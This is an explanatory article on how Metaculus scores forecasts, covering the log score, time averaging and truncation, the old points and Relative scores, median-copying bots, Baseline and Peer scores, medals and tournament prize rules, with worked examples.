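# How Metaculus scores forecasts: points, Baseline and Peer scores, and questions about AI

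## The log score, and how Metaculus averages it over time

Metaculus is an online platform where people and AI programs give probabilities for future events and receive scores once the outcomes are known. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin created it, and by 2026 it held more than 3.2 million predictions on some 22,000 questions, according to Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*. Unlike traders in a prediction market, its forecasters buy no shares and stake no money, as Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains. They compete for medals, places on yearly leaderboards and cash prizes in tournaments, all of which depend on their scores.

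According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, a binary question resolves Yes or No. A multiple-choice question lists options, exactly one of which will turn out to be correct, and a forecaster's probabilities for them must sum to 100%. On a numeric or date question, the forecaster draws a curve over a range of values, higher where the answer seems more likely. Metaculus combines the forecasts on each question into a Community Prediction, the median of every forecaster's latest forecast, with more weight on recent ones. The weights grow as e^√n, where n is a forecast's position from oldest to newest, so on a question with 100 forecasters, about ten new forecasts are enough to shift the result substantially. The Community Prediction excludes bots' forecasts by default and is hidden when a question first opens.

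### Why a logarithm

Forecasters can gain by misstating their beliefs under the most obvious scoring rule, which awards them the probability they gave to what happened (0.8 for an 80% forecast that comes true, 0.2 for one that does not). Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows this with a forecaster who is asked whether the next roll of a fair die will be a six and knows that the chance is one in six, about 17%. A forecaster who honestly says 17% earns 0.83 on five rolls in six and 0.17 on the other, for an average of 0.72. One who says 5% earns 0.95 on five rolls and 0.05 on the other, for an average of 0.80. Saying 0% would earn the highest average, 0.83, because the expected score under this rule is a straight-line function of the stated probability and is therefore highest at one end of the range.

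The log score replaces the probability with its natural logarithm:

log score = ln P(outcome)

Here P(outcome) is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Certainty in the right answer scores 0, and any other forecast on a yes-or-no question scores below 0. An 80% forecast scores −0.22 if it comes true and −1.61 if it does not. Some writers reverse the sign, so that lower is better. For the die, claiming 5% now averages −0.54, claiming 30% averages about −0.50, and the honest 17% does best, at −0.45.

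This holds for any belief, and the proof is short. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of Yes is p, and reports q. The expected log score is

E(q) = p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

and its slope with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q). Setting the slope to zero gives p(1 − q) = q(1 − p), hence q = p. The slope is positive below that point and negative above it, so no other report does as well. With several options the forecaster maximises the sum of pᵢ ln qᵢ while the qᵢ add up to 1, and the answer is again to report each pᵢ as it is. A rule under which honesty gives the best expected score in this way is a proper scoring rule.

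Multiplying the score by a positive number doesn't change which report maximizes a forecaster's expected score. Neither does subtracting an amount the report cannot affect, such as the score of a coin-flip guess or of a rival. Metaculus has made adjustments of this kind in each of its scoring systems, including the Baseline and Peer scores in use since November 2023.

The logarithm is nearly flat close to 1 and falls steeply close to 0, so extreme forecasts risk a large loss for a small gain. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and lowers it by 2.3 if they are wrong. The loss is about 254 times the gain, so the move improves the expected score only if the forecaster is more than about 99.6% sure.

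The best-known alternative is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No), averaged over questions. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25, the benchmark in *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*. The Brier score is also proper, so both scores reward honest forecasts. *Scores and medals* (Sylvain, 2023), the notebook in which Metaculus set out its design choices, explains that the platform kept the log score because it is more sensitive below 10% and above 90%, and forecasting consequential tail events is one of the platform's main goals. If one forecaster gave 1% to an event, another gave 0.1%, and the event happened, their Brier scores would be 0.980 and 0.998, while their log scores would be −4.6 and −6.9. When a rare event happens, having understated its probability tenfold lowers the log score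 by 2.3, however rare the event was.

That sensitivity makes individual results volatile. One wrong forecast at 99.9% lowers a forecaster's total log score by about as much as ten forecasts of 50%. Young notes in *Scoring Rules* that the log score punishes overconfidence more than underconfidence, so forecasters may be tempted to be too cautious. Shading a forecast towards 50% lowers the expected score, as exaggerating it does, but a forecaster who has answered few questions may reasonably care about volatility as well as the expected score.

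A forecast of 0% for something that then happened would score minus infinity, so Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. The limit has a small drawback in that a forecaster who thinks a catastrophe has a one in ten thousand chance has to enter one in a thousand, even though Metaculus chose the logarithm for the sake of forecasts at this end of the scale.

### Numeric and date questions

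On a continuous range any single exact value has probability zero, so the log score needs a substitute for P(outcome). Metaculus uses the probability density, the height of the forecaster's curve at the value that occurred:

log score = ln pdf(outcome)

Metaculus measures this height on a scale where the whole range has length 1. A flat curve then has height 1 everywhere, so it scores 0 whatever the outcome. Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1, so a forecaster who concentrates the curve around the right value gets a positive log score. The platform adds a uniform layer of height 0.01 to every curve, which keeps the worst score within the range at about −4.6, the same as giving 1% to the correct answer on a binary question. It also caps the curve's height at about 35, which limits the best score to about +3.6. On questions that only take separate values, such as a count of rainy days,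 the platform uses the probability of the correct value, with a minimum of 0.01 divided by the number of possible values in the range.

Many ranges have an open end, which means that the answer may lie beyond it. Metaculus collects only the total probability that the forecaster placed past the bound, not a curve, and scores that total as if the question had been "Will the value be above the upper bound?". A forecaster who left 20% for dates after the end of the range scores ln 0.2, or −1.6, whether the event comes a month or a century after the range ends. This matters for long-range date questions, including those about AI.

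The density rule has a consequence that surprises many users. In a guide to tournament scoring, Metaculus (2022) works through a question about next year's GDP on which the outcome is 2.0:

| Forecaster | Centre of the curve | Distance from the outcome | Density at 2.0 | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.18 | −1.71 |
| B | 2.5 (much wider than A's) | 0.5 | 0.36 | −1.02 |
| C | 2.4 (very narrow) | 0.4 | 0.09 | −2.41 |

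C's central estimate was nearly right and closer than the others, but C got the worst score because C was far too confident. C's curve was so narrow that it had almost no height at 2.0, while B's wide curve still had some.

The log score is a local rule, which means it depends only on the height of the forecaster's curve at the true value. In Young's example, two forecasters who gave the same probability to the final number of goals in a soccer match get the same log score, even if one put the rest of their probability on absurd results and the other on near misses. A global rule uses the whole curve, and the usual one is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It adds up, across the range, the squared gap between the forecaster's cumulative probability and a step from 0 to 1 at the true value. CRPS therefore penalizes probability far from the true value more than probability close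 to it.

Local and global scores are both proper, and Metaculus considered switching to a global one. Sylvain reports that in a survey of users, many found it counterintuitive that the local score gives no credit for being close. Many also disliked how global scores treat forecasts with two peaks, because a forecaster can put a tall peak on the right answer and still lose points for the other peak. The results were fairly evenly split, and Metaculus kept the local score, which it had always used and which is somewhat simpler. There is still a practical case for a global score. A local score depends on one point of the curve, so a small change in the outcome can move a narrow forecast from excellent to terrible, and it takes more questions to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

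### Averaging over time

A Metaculus question may stay open for years, and forecasters can revise their forecasts as often as they like. Each forecast counts in proportion to how long it was in effect. If S(t) is the score of the forecast in effect at time t, the forecaster's score for the question is the average of S(t) from the question's opening to its scheduled close.

Metaculus illustrates this with a five-day question that resolves Yes, using the Baseline score, where 0 means no better than chance and 100 means a perfect forecast. A forecaster first predicts 40% on the second day, then moves to 70% on the third and 80% on the fifth. The daily scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27. The fourth day counts because the 70% forecast still stood. By default, Metaculus now withdraws a forecast after a tenth of the question's life unless the forecaster renews it. After a withdrawal,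 the forecaster scores 0 again.

The zero for the first day makes sense only because Metaculus subtracts a benchmark from the raw log score. Raw log scores on a yes-or-no question are never positive, so if absence scored zero, the best strategy would be not to forecast. After the subtraction, zero means matching the benchmark, so anyone who expects to beat it has a reason to start early.

Metaculus adopted an early form of time averaging in October 2016. Its *New scoring system* (2016) says that the change rewards forecasters for being right for as long as possible, whereas previously they could wait until the end to predict. It also notes a drawback, which is that a last-minute forecast now has very little effect. Sylvain adds that people consult Metaculus for up-to-date probabilities, and that time averaging rewards forecasters for keeping them up to date. But the score then reflects both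 judgment and how diligently forecasters update, so someone with excellent judgment who forecasts once and never updates can finish behind someone who follows the news. Sylvain concedes that this makes superior judgment harder to measure.

### Questions that end early

Some questions can end early. "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" resolves Yes on the day of a landing, but it can resolve No only in 2030. Averaging the score over only the time that such a question was open is improper, even though the log score at each instant is proper.

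Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates the problem using the example of Alex, a forecaster who wants to predict whether they will be fired this year. Alex has a performance review this week, with a 20% chance of failing it and being fired immediately. If Alex passes, there is still a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. The honest forecast is 24% this week (20% + 80% × 5%) and 5% for the remaining 51 weeks. A forecaster gaming the score would predict 99% this week and 5% afterwards. The alternative to plain averaging is truncation, in which Metaculus scores the time between an early resolution and the scheduled close as zero and includes it in the average.

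| What happens | Chance | Honest, no truncation | Gaming, no truncation | Honest, truncation | Gaming, truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fired this week | 20% | −106 | +99 | −2 | +2 |
| Fired at the end of the year | 4% | −328 | −324 | −328 | −324 |
| Not fired | 76% | +92 | +80 | +92 | +80 |
| Expected score | | +36 | +68 | +56 | +48 |

Without truncation, gaming the score yields almost twice as many points as honest forecasting, entirely because of how the first week is weighted. If Alex loses the job that week, it is the entire question and its score counts in full. Otherwise, it is one week of 52. A high first-week forecast therefore gets its full score when it is right and only 1/52 of its penalty when it is wrong. With these weights, the earlier derivation gives a best first-week forecast of (0.20 + 0.04/52) ÷ (0.20 + 0.80/52), or about 93%, for an expected score of about +70.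 With truncation, every week has a weight of 1/52 whatever happens, and the same calculation gives 24%.

Metaculus suggests thinking of each day as a separate question, with a weight that nobody may change after seeing the answer. For scores that compare forecasters with one another, it also suggests imagining that the question had stayed open and that everyone, knowing the answer, had entered it as their forecast. Their scores would then be equal, so every difference between them would be zero.

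Other platforms have had the same problem. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that the participation-weighted Brier score of Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, is not proper, and that it encourages inflated early forecasts on questions that can end early in only one way. The paper gives a hypothetical example in response to the objection that few questions are like this. The example is a question asked at the start of the Cuban missile crisis about the chance of a nuclear exchange within two years. The distortion would have been strongest on this question, for which people badly needed an accurate probability.

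Truncation gives a forecaster who was right about an early event very little credit. Alex's 99% earned +2. Forecasters often ask for retroactive closure instead, which moves the closing date back to just before the event so that the average includes no empty time. Metaculus allows this only where the timing has no bearing on the answer. Weather may delay a rocket launch by weeks without changing its chance of success, so a question about that success can close retroactively. A question about an election that the government may call early cannot, because governments tend to call elections when they expect to win. Metaculus approved some questions with improper closure clauses in the past, including one on when the number of working satellites would pass 5,000. Its policy is to ignore such clauses when it resolves the question.

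Truncation equalises the weights but doesn't correct for forecasters' impatience. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) argues that forecasters who prefer earlier rewards have a reason to misreport on any question that might resolve early, even under a strictly proper score. The paper looks for this effect on Metaculus by comparing calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, on questions with a fixed resolution date and questions that resolve early if the event happens.

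## Metaculus points and relative log scores, up to 2024

Until November 2023, the main score on Metaculus was a running total called Metaculus points. Metaculus used it to rank users across the site and, until 2021, to divide tournament prizes. In April 2021, Metaculus introduced a separate tournament rule that compared each forecast with the community median and converted the result into a share of the prize money.

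### Metaculus points

In its *Scores FAQ*, Metaculus gives the points for a forecast at any moment as

S = a(N) × L + b(N) × B

where N is the number of forecasters on the question. L compares the forecast with a coin flip. It is the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome divided by 0.5, so a forecast of 50% gets 0 and a confident correct one gets almost 1. B is a betting score between −2 and 2, which depends on what everyone else predicted. The two weights grow with the number of forecasters:

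a(N) = 45 + 15 log₂(1 + N/30)

b(N) = 30 log₂(1 + N/30)

With 30 forecasters, a is 60 and b is 30. A forecast of 80% then earns about 41 points from the first part if the event happens (60 × log₂ 1.6) and loses about 79 if it does not (60 × log₂ 0.4). The betting part adds or subtracts up to 60, so a user could still lose points on a good forecast if the bets went badly enough. The two parts have equal weights at 210 forecasters, and the betting part has the larger weight when there are more.

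An older Metaculus demonstration page defines the bets as bets against every other forecaster, each at the odds implied by the other person's forecast. Suppose one forecaster says 80% and another says 20%. The first in effect buys a share in Yes at the second's price of 20 cents, gaining 0.8 if the event happens and losing 0.2 if it does not. The second in effect sells such a share at the first's price of 80 cents, losing 0.2 if the event happens and gaining 0.8 if it does not. Together they gain 0.6 either way. In an ordinary bet one side's gain is the other's loss, but here each side gets the other's price, so any two forecasters who disagree make a combined gain equal to the gap between their forecasts.

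(The demonstration page, which Metaculus now marks as obsolete, also describes an overall mix for the points that differs from the formula above. It combines a log score with another version of the bet and scales the relative part by log(1 + n/20). Figures from one version do not fit the other. In the version with a(N) and b(N), Metaculus also replaced the actual spread of forecasts with a smooth curve fitted to it, to save computation.)

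The surplus let forecasters earn points without knowing anything about a question. If a question has 30 forecasters, half at 20% and half at 80%, and a newcomer says 50%, L is zero, but the bets against the two groups average +0.3 whether or not the event happens. The limits of −2 and 2 imply that Metaculus doubled these amounts, so the newcomer gets about 18 points, or slightly fewer after the smoothing. With 300 forecasters split the same way, b is about 104 and the same forecast earns about 62 points. Because the leaderboard added up points instead of averaging them, the quickest way to climb it was to answer many questions, especially popular ones.

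*Mantic Monday*, a blog column, reports that in 2021 the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Ross Rheingans-Yoo publicly accepted that the rule was proper but objected that it gave people the wrong reasons to take part. Someone who spent a second on each of a thousand questions would outscore someone who spent an hour on one. On a prediction market the same person would lose money, because only people with information the current price doesn't reflect can expect a profit. Metaculus' co-founder Anthony Aguirre replied that the small surplus was deliberate, because the site becomes more useful as people make more predictions. A correct forecast still earns far more than a careless one, and the best strategy for a user who wants points without effort is to repeat the existing Community Prediction, which leaves it unchanged.

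Nuño Sempere and Alex Lawsen observe in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that copied forecasts make the aggregate slow to respond to news, because users who copy to collect points seldom update their forecasts. One of the two, then among the top 50 on Metaculus, judged that blindly copying the median could bring a new user into the top 100 within a few months. They also found that at least one of the ten highest-ranked users had done worse per question than the Community Prediction. A high points total was therefore good evidence that a user was active, but much weaker evidence that the user was skilled.

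Aguirre's defence is sound if points are meant to attract forecasts, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know whose forecasts to trust. Metaculus conceded in 2023 that mixing two comparisons, with weights that depended on the number of forecasters, had made points much harder to understand and interpret. That obscurity may have had an advantage, because users may find it harder to exploit a score they don't understand. Sempere's *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* lists obscurity among the ways to protect a contest. Metaculus also changed the formula in May 2022, when it dropped a 50% bonus awarded at a question's close and multiplied points by 1.5 instead.

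### Relative scores and tournament prizes

Prize money made the difficulties more pressing. In *Introducing Fortified Essays & Incentive-Compatible Kelly Strategy for Metaculus Tournaments*, Gaia Dempsey, Metaculus's chief executive, and Max Wainwright, its chief technology officer, set out what a prize rule had to do. It had to divide a fixed fund without giving anyone a negative prize, and they wanted the best forecasters to win many times more than novices. Above all, they wanted the rule to be incentive-compatible, meaning that forecasters should do best by reporting what they believe.

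Paying people in proportion to an ordinary proper score fails the third requirement. If the score can never be negative, the best possible forecaster gets at most twice as much as someone who always says 50%. With one minus the Brier score, for example, a perfect forecaster earns 1 per question and someone who always says 50% earns 0.75.

Their solution came from the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much of their money a gambler should stake so that it grows fastest in the long run. If the gambler gives Yes a probability p, and the market's price for Yes is a lower number m, they should stake a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of their money on Yes. With a belief of 60% and a price of 50%, the gambler stakes a fifth and ends up with 1.2 times the original sum after a win or 0.8 times after a loss. In general, a Kelly bettor's wealth changes by a factor equal to the probability they gave to what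 happened, divided by the market's probability for it. Over several bets these factors multiply, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so a Kelly bettor's final wealth depends only on their log scores relative to the market's.

Metaculus put the community median in place of the market price. This gives the Relative score,

Relative score = ln(forecast / community median)

which the platform averaged over the life of each question and added up over the tournament. A forecaster's "take" was then

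take = coverage × e^(total Relative score)

Coverage is the fraction of the questions' lifetime during which the forecaster had a standing forecast. It is meant to stop people from relying on the median and then claiming a prize at the last minute. Each forecaster received a share of the prize fund equal to their take divided by the sum of everyone's takes. The leaderboards used base-2 logarithms until April 2022 and natural logarithms after that, but the change did not affect ranks or prizes.

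In its 2022 guide, Metaculus works through a small example tournament with a $1,000 prize fund, three questions lasting four days each, three human forecasters and a bot. The bot only copies the median, which is hidden for the first two days of each question, so it starts forecasting on the third day.

The first question is whether the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2021, and it resolves Yes. B joins on the second day with a forecast of 90%, when the median is 25%, and scores ln(90/25), or 1.28, for that day. By the third day the median has risen to 55%, and B's daily score falls to 0.49. B scores zero for the first day and averages 0.57. The second question is the one about next year's GDP on which B's wide curve beat C's narrow one. B keeps improving the curve during the four days until, at the correct value, it is about eleven times as high as the median. The third question is whether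 the S&P 500 index will close above 4,500 by the end of the week. It does on the third day, and everyone scores zero for the fourth. B gave it only a 10% chance and gets a slightly negative score.

| Forecaster | Olympics | GDP | S&P 500 | Total | Coverage | Take | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.33 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.23 | 83% | 0.66 | $108 |
| B | +0.57 | +1.46 | −0.17 | +1.85 | 75% | 4.78 | $779 |
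| C | −0.19 | −0.69 | 0.00 | −0.89 | 67% | 0.27 | $45 |
| Bot | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 42% | 0.42 | $68 |

B wins more than three quarters of the money, mostly because of the GDP question, where a score of 1.46 multiplies B's take by e^1.46, or 4.3. The bot scores zero on every question because it forecasts the median, and the logarithm of the median divided by itself is zero. It still wins more than C, whose own forecasts were wrong.

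### The median-copying bot and the hidden period

The first version of the rule, from April to November 2021, showed the median at all times. Under this version, the bot in the example would have had about twice the coverage and won about twice as much. The problem was worse in real tournaments. Metaculus calculated that a bot copying the median would have finished first in its Trade Signal Tournament and won about 15% of the prize money while adding no information. If its owner had shared the program with ten friends, the copies would almost certainly have won most of the prize money.

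Metaculus responded in November 2021 by adding a hidden period at the start of each question, when forecasters can't see the Community Prediction. Tournament organisers could also decide how much of the coverage forecasters had to earn during that period. The organisers of Metaculus' *Real-Time Pandemic Decision Making* (2021), a contest on COVID-19 in Virginia and one of the first with a hidden period, set that share at 100%. Questions stayed open for up to three weeks and the median was hidden for the first few days, so anyone who waited to see it had no coverage and could win nothing. With the same setting in the miniature tournament, the bot's prize falls from $68 to $0, and A, B and C receive $149, $799 and $52.

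A better bot would enter 50% while the median was hidden and copy the median afterwards. It would have full coverage but score poorly in the first few days. In a preliminary analysis of data from Trade Signal and another tournament, Metaculus estimated that hiding the median for 20% to 30% of each question's life would put even this bot in the lower half of the ranking, where it would win very little money. Hiding the median throughout would have removed the problem, but partners and the public come to Metaculus for the median, so the company chose to publish it and accept that it would reward individual skill a little less accurately.

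### Does the prize rule reward honesty?

Dempsey and Wainwright called their rule incentive-compatible, with two qualifications. First, each forecaster's take is included in the sum it is divided by, which matters mainly for someone who already dominates the tournament. Second, and more seriously, honest forecasting approximately maximises the expected logarithm of the prize rather than the expected prize.

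The size of that second gap follows from the formula. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 60% chance, the median is 50%, and the other players' takes stay fixed. An honest forecast multiplies the forecaster's take by 1.2 if the event happens and by 0.8 if it doesn't. A forecast of 99.9%, the highest the site accepts, multiplies it by 1.998 or 0.002.

| Forecast | If Yes (60%) | If No (40%) | Expected take | Expected logarithm of the take |
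|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.04 | +0.02 |
| 99.9% | 1.998 | 0.002 | 1.20 | −2.07 |

An honest forecast does far better than the wild overstatement when judged by the logarithm, but worse when judged by the amount of money, at least while the forecaster's take is a small part of the total.

Dempsey and Wainwright answered that, over enough questions, people who try to maximise their expected prize will probably lose everything on an all-or-nothing bet, so the eventual winner will almost surely be somebody who maximised the logarithm. They were also considering letting forecasters carry winnings into the next tournament, where the money would compound as a gambler's does.

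The formula allows a check of this argument too. Let every question in a tournament be like the one above, with independent outcomes, and let the forecaster face thirty rivals who match the median throughout and so have a take of 1 each. The forecaster's expected share of the prize fund is then:

| Forecast on every question | 10 questions | 30 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | 4.6% | 8.7% |
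| 70% | 6.0% | 11.3% |
| 80% | 6.3% | 7.4% |
| 99.9% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |

Extreme exaggeration is ruinous, as Dempsey and Wainwright expected, but moderate exaggeration still raises the expected prize. With ten questions, saying 80% instead of 60% raises it by about a third, and with thirty questions, saying 70% does about the same. The best forecast is less exaggerated in a longer tournament, but it is still above 60%. The rivals are artificially uniform and real forecasters don't know the median's errors in advance, so the figures only illustrate the direction of the incentive. *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule*, an earlier academic proposal, also treated forecasters as Kelly bettors who share a pool, and it states in its abstract that the score is not proper.

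The exponential also concentrated the prize money. Sylvain's *New Tournament Scoring* found that in past tournaments the best forecaster had received on average 41% of the prize fund, and the top ten together 61%. The rule tends to give everything to one person as the number of questions grows, so adding questions, the remedy for exaggeration, made the prizes more lopsided. According to Sylvain's *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, a single user won over 90% in some tournaments, and people who fell behind early had little reason to continue. A good forecaster who joined halfway through could expect about 39% of what they would have won from the start, since they had half the coverage and half the time to build up a score.

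### Sempere and Lawsen's criticisms

Top-heavy prizes distort forecasts even when the scoring rule is proper. Witkowski, Vaughan and colleagues (2021) explain that a single prize for the best scorer favours more extreme forecasts, because they are more likely to come first. Sempere gives the example of a contest with one prize and a question about Joe Biden's margin in Georgia. A close race was the most likely result, but most entrants would predict one, so an entrant who wanted to win had a better chance by predicting a large margin, which few others had chosen.

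Sempere and Lawsen measured this effect by simulating a tournament of five numeric questions, with prizes for the top three. One player knew the true probabilities and competed against 30 others. Honest forecasts put this player in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting the forecast on one question raised that to 16.2%, and changing the width of the curve on two questions raised it to 17.3%. Even a player who knows every probability usually finishes outside the top three, because luck has a large effect on the results when there are only five questions.

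Metaculus had already replied to the blog post that preceded the paper. It planned to give contests enough questions, probably more than 20, that nobody would have a realistic chance of winning by taking extreme positions. The simulation partly supports this, since after roughly ten questions there was much less to gain from distorting any one of them. Sempere suggested a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets. Metaculus thought this was a good fix for contests with too few questions but wasn't enthusiastic about it in general, and noted that paying everyone strictly by accuracy could count as betting and raise legal problems. The take rule of 2021 removed the gap between third and fourth place, although a forecaster could still gain by exaggerating on every question at once.

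*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* also argues that competition discourages people from sharing what they know, a problem that adding more questions doesn't fix. Someone who posts an insight in the comments improves rivals' forecasts and so gets a smaller share of the prize. In a tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes, the organisers resorted to requiring at least three comments from each participant. One top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen about commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with money at stake, after realising that it was better not to share. Nine of the ten leading users had commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they forecast. These percentages can't establish the cause, because there is no comparison group without such incentives and many people would rather forecast than write anyway. But the incentive is clearly against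 sharing, and Metaculus agreed in its reply that it needed more ways to reward collaboration.

Ordinary participants complained that their Relative scores were usually negative. Disagreement among forecasters had created a surplus of Metaculus points, but it created a deficit under the Relative score. If three people forecast 20%, 50% and 80%, their scores average −0.15 whether the answer is Yes or No, because the logarithm penalises a forecast on the wrong side of the median more than it rewards one on the right side. The median is also hard to beat. Metaculus reported in 2023 that most forecasters had negative Relative scores, that many found this demoralising, and that it put people off entering tournaments. The score was also awkward for Metaculus itself, because any improvement to the Community Prediction would have lowered the scores of everyone measured against it.

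## Baseline and Peer scores since November 2023

In November 2023 Metaculus replaced its points with two separate scores. The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance, and the Peer score compares it with the other forecasts on the same question. The points had mixed these two comparisons, and Metaculus hoped that separating them would let people weigh each one for themselves. The Baseline score replaced the points as a score that users can reliably raise with time and effort, and the Peer score was meant to replace the Relative score. Metaculus multiplies both by 100 because most people in its user survey preferred scores that go up to 100.

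### The Baseline score

To get a Baseline score, Metaculus takes the forecaster's log score, subtracts the log score of an even spread of probability over all outcomes, and divides the result by a scale that depends on the question type. In Metaculus's formulas below, P is the forecaster's probability for the outcome that occurred.

Yes-or-no question: 100 × (ln P − ln 0.5) / ln 2

Multiple choice with N options: 100 × (ln P − ln(1/N)) / ln N

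Numeric or date question: 100 × (ln pdf(outcome) − ln b) / 2

With the scales ln 2 and ln N, a certain and correct forecast scores exactly 100. A density has no such maximum, so Metaculus chose the numeric scale of 2 by experiment, so that numeric and yes-or-no scores would have about the same average. In November 2023 both averaged +13. The number b is 1 if the range is closed at both ends, 0.95 if one end is open and 0.9 if both are, because the flat baseline sets aside 5% for each open end.

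The lowest possible Baseline score differs a good deal between question types. A forecaster who gave 0.1% to the correct answer gets −897 on a yes-or-no question but only −232 on a question with eight options. The penalty is smaller with eight options because the baseline gave the correct one only 12.5%, and because the formula divides by a number three times as large.

### The Peer score

The Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and the log scores of all the others, times 100. An average of logarithms is the logarithm of a geometric mean (the Nth root of the product of N numbers), so the formula shortens to

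Peer score = 100 × ln(forecast / geometric mean of the other forecasts)

where every forecast again means the probability, or density, at the outcome that occurred. Suppose three people forecast 90%, 60% and 30% on a question that resolves Yes:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Baseline score | Geometric mean of the other two | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | +85 | 42% | +75 |
| B | 60% | +26 | 52% | +14 |
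| C | 30% | −74 | 73% | −90 |

Before rounding, the Peer scores add up to zero, as they always do, because each difference between two forecasters counts once for one and once against the other. This resolved the complaint that most people had negative Relative scores. Metaculus credits Nuño Sempere, who had criticised its earlier tournaments, with the idea that led to the Peer score.

Peer scores on yes-or-no questions can range from −691 to +691, according to Metaculus. On numeric questions the limits are ±408, half of what the published formula gives for the tallest and lowest curves the site allows (100 × ln(35/0.01) is 816). Metaculus therefore seems to divide numeric Peer scores by 2 as well, although the formula doesn't include this division.

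The average forecaster gets a Peer score of zero, but the Community Prediction usually scores higher. In the example, the median is 60% and the geometric mean of all three forecasts is 54.5%, so the median scores about +10. If the question had resolved No, the three forecasters' probabilities for that outcome would have been 10%, 40% and 70%, with a geometric mean of 30%, and the median of 40% would have scored +28. The median can score above zero either way because the two geometric means add up to only 85%, while its own two probabilities add up to 100%. It can also score below zero. If the forecasts are 20%, 20% and 90% and the question resolves Yes, the median scores −50. The arithmetic mean of the forecasts can never have a negative Peer score, because it is never smaller than the geometric mean.

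A question about COVID boosters in Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* shows how far apart the two scores can be. The community's median forecast was that 19.7% of American adults would report having had the updated vaccine, and the answer was 19.2%. The Community Prediction got a Baseline score of 101.6 but a Peer score of only 8.2, because most of the forecasters it combined had also done well. Peer scores correct for easy questions in this way, so they are better for comparing people who answered different questions. Peer scores also allowed Metaculus to improve its aggregate without lowering anyone's score.

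### Leaderboards and medals

Metaculus ranks forecasters' accuracy on two leaderboards. Baseline Accuracy is the sum of a user's Baseline scores, so it favours people who answer many questions. Peer Accuracy averages a user's Peer scores and is meant for people who work hard on a few questions.

Metaculus tried several ways to rank users by average Peer score. When it used the plain average, the winners had answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. It then required at least 30 questions, and the winners had answered between 30 and 40. With a higher or lower threshold, the winners still clustered just above it, and anyone one question short was excluded. Luck averages out slowly. If questions are independent, an average over 10 of them has twice the standard deviation of an average over 40, so people who have barely qualified fill the top of any such ranking.

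Metaculus solved this by adding scores of 0 until every forecaster had at least 40 questions. A forecaster who averaged +60 on ten questions then gets 600/40, or +15, and ranks below someone who averaged +20 on forty. The added zeros also change how much luck affects the ten-question forecaster's score, which now varies half as much as the forty-question forecaster's instead of twice as much.

Metaculus changed the calculation in 2024. According to its *Medals FAQ*, it now divides the sum of a user's Peer scores by the sum of their coverage, treating any total coverage below 30 as 30. The plain average had discouraged people from joining a question late. Suppose someone averages +20 on forty questions with full coverage, then enters another at its halfway point and does as well as usual. They earn +10 on it, because the first half counts as zero. This lowers their plain average to 810/41,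 or 19.8, while their average under the new rule stays at 810/40.5, or 20.

The top 1% of forecasters in a period get gold medals, the next 1% silver and the next 3% bronze. Periods last one, two, five, ten or more years, and each question belongs to the shortest period that contains both its opening and its scheduled close. It stays in that period even if it resolves early, for much the same reason that Metaculus truncates scores. Metaculus gives the example of ten five-year questions, each with a 50% chance of resolving Yes this week and otherwise certain to resolve No at the end. An optimist who predicted 99% on all of them would look very good next week, when only the Yes questions had resolved, but very bad five years later.

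Medals depend on rank, and ranking can reward dishonest forecasts even when the underlying score is proper. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding more questions does not always solve this problem. It considers a contest with a single winner in which one forecaster knows that each event is 90% likely to go a certain way and all the others say 50%. With 32 or more events, the informed forecaster has a better chance of winning by reporting 70% than by reporting close to 90%. The informed forecaster already has a large lead, and moderate forecasts protect it by making the final score less variable. Forecasters who are behind have an incentive to take extreme positions instead. The paper also shows that two contestants will be roughly honest if each is unsure enough about the other. Its results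 apply only loosely to percentile medals because it uses the Brier score and a single prize. They apply more directly to a 2024 contest that Metaculus ran with the blogger Scott Alexander, which paid fixed sums from $1,000 for first place to $200 for fifth. Metaculus noted on the contest page that its other tournaments divide prizes differently, in line with proper scoring rules.

### Tournament prizes since March 2024

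Since March 2024, a forecaster's rank in those other tournaments has depended on the sum of their Peer scores, with zero for any question they skipped. Their share of the prize money is proportional to the square of that sum, and anyone with a negative total gets nothing. In an example by Sylvain, a $1,000 tournament has 30 questions and five entrants. One entrant scores +40 on every question and finishes with 1,200 points and $762. An equally good forecaster who joins halfway through gets 600 points and $190, and a third with 300 points gets $48. The other two have negative totals.

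Sylvain found that the simpler method of paying in proportion to the total score spread the money too thinly, so Metaculus tested squares and exponentials of both new scores on past tournaments. The exponential versions used each forecaster's average score multiplied by a fixed number of questions, so that prizes wouldn't become more concentrated as a tournament grew.

| Prize rule | Average share of the best forecaster | Average share of the top ten | Prize for joining halfway, compared with joining at the start |
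|---|---|---|---|
| Relative scores (2021 rule) | 41% | 61% | 39% |
| Square of Baseline total | 12% | 59% | 25% |
| Square of Peer total | 21% | 73% | 25% |
| Exponential of Baseline, 15 questions | 26% | 76% | 3% |
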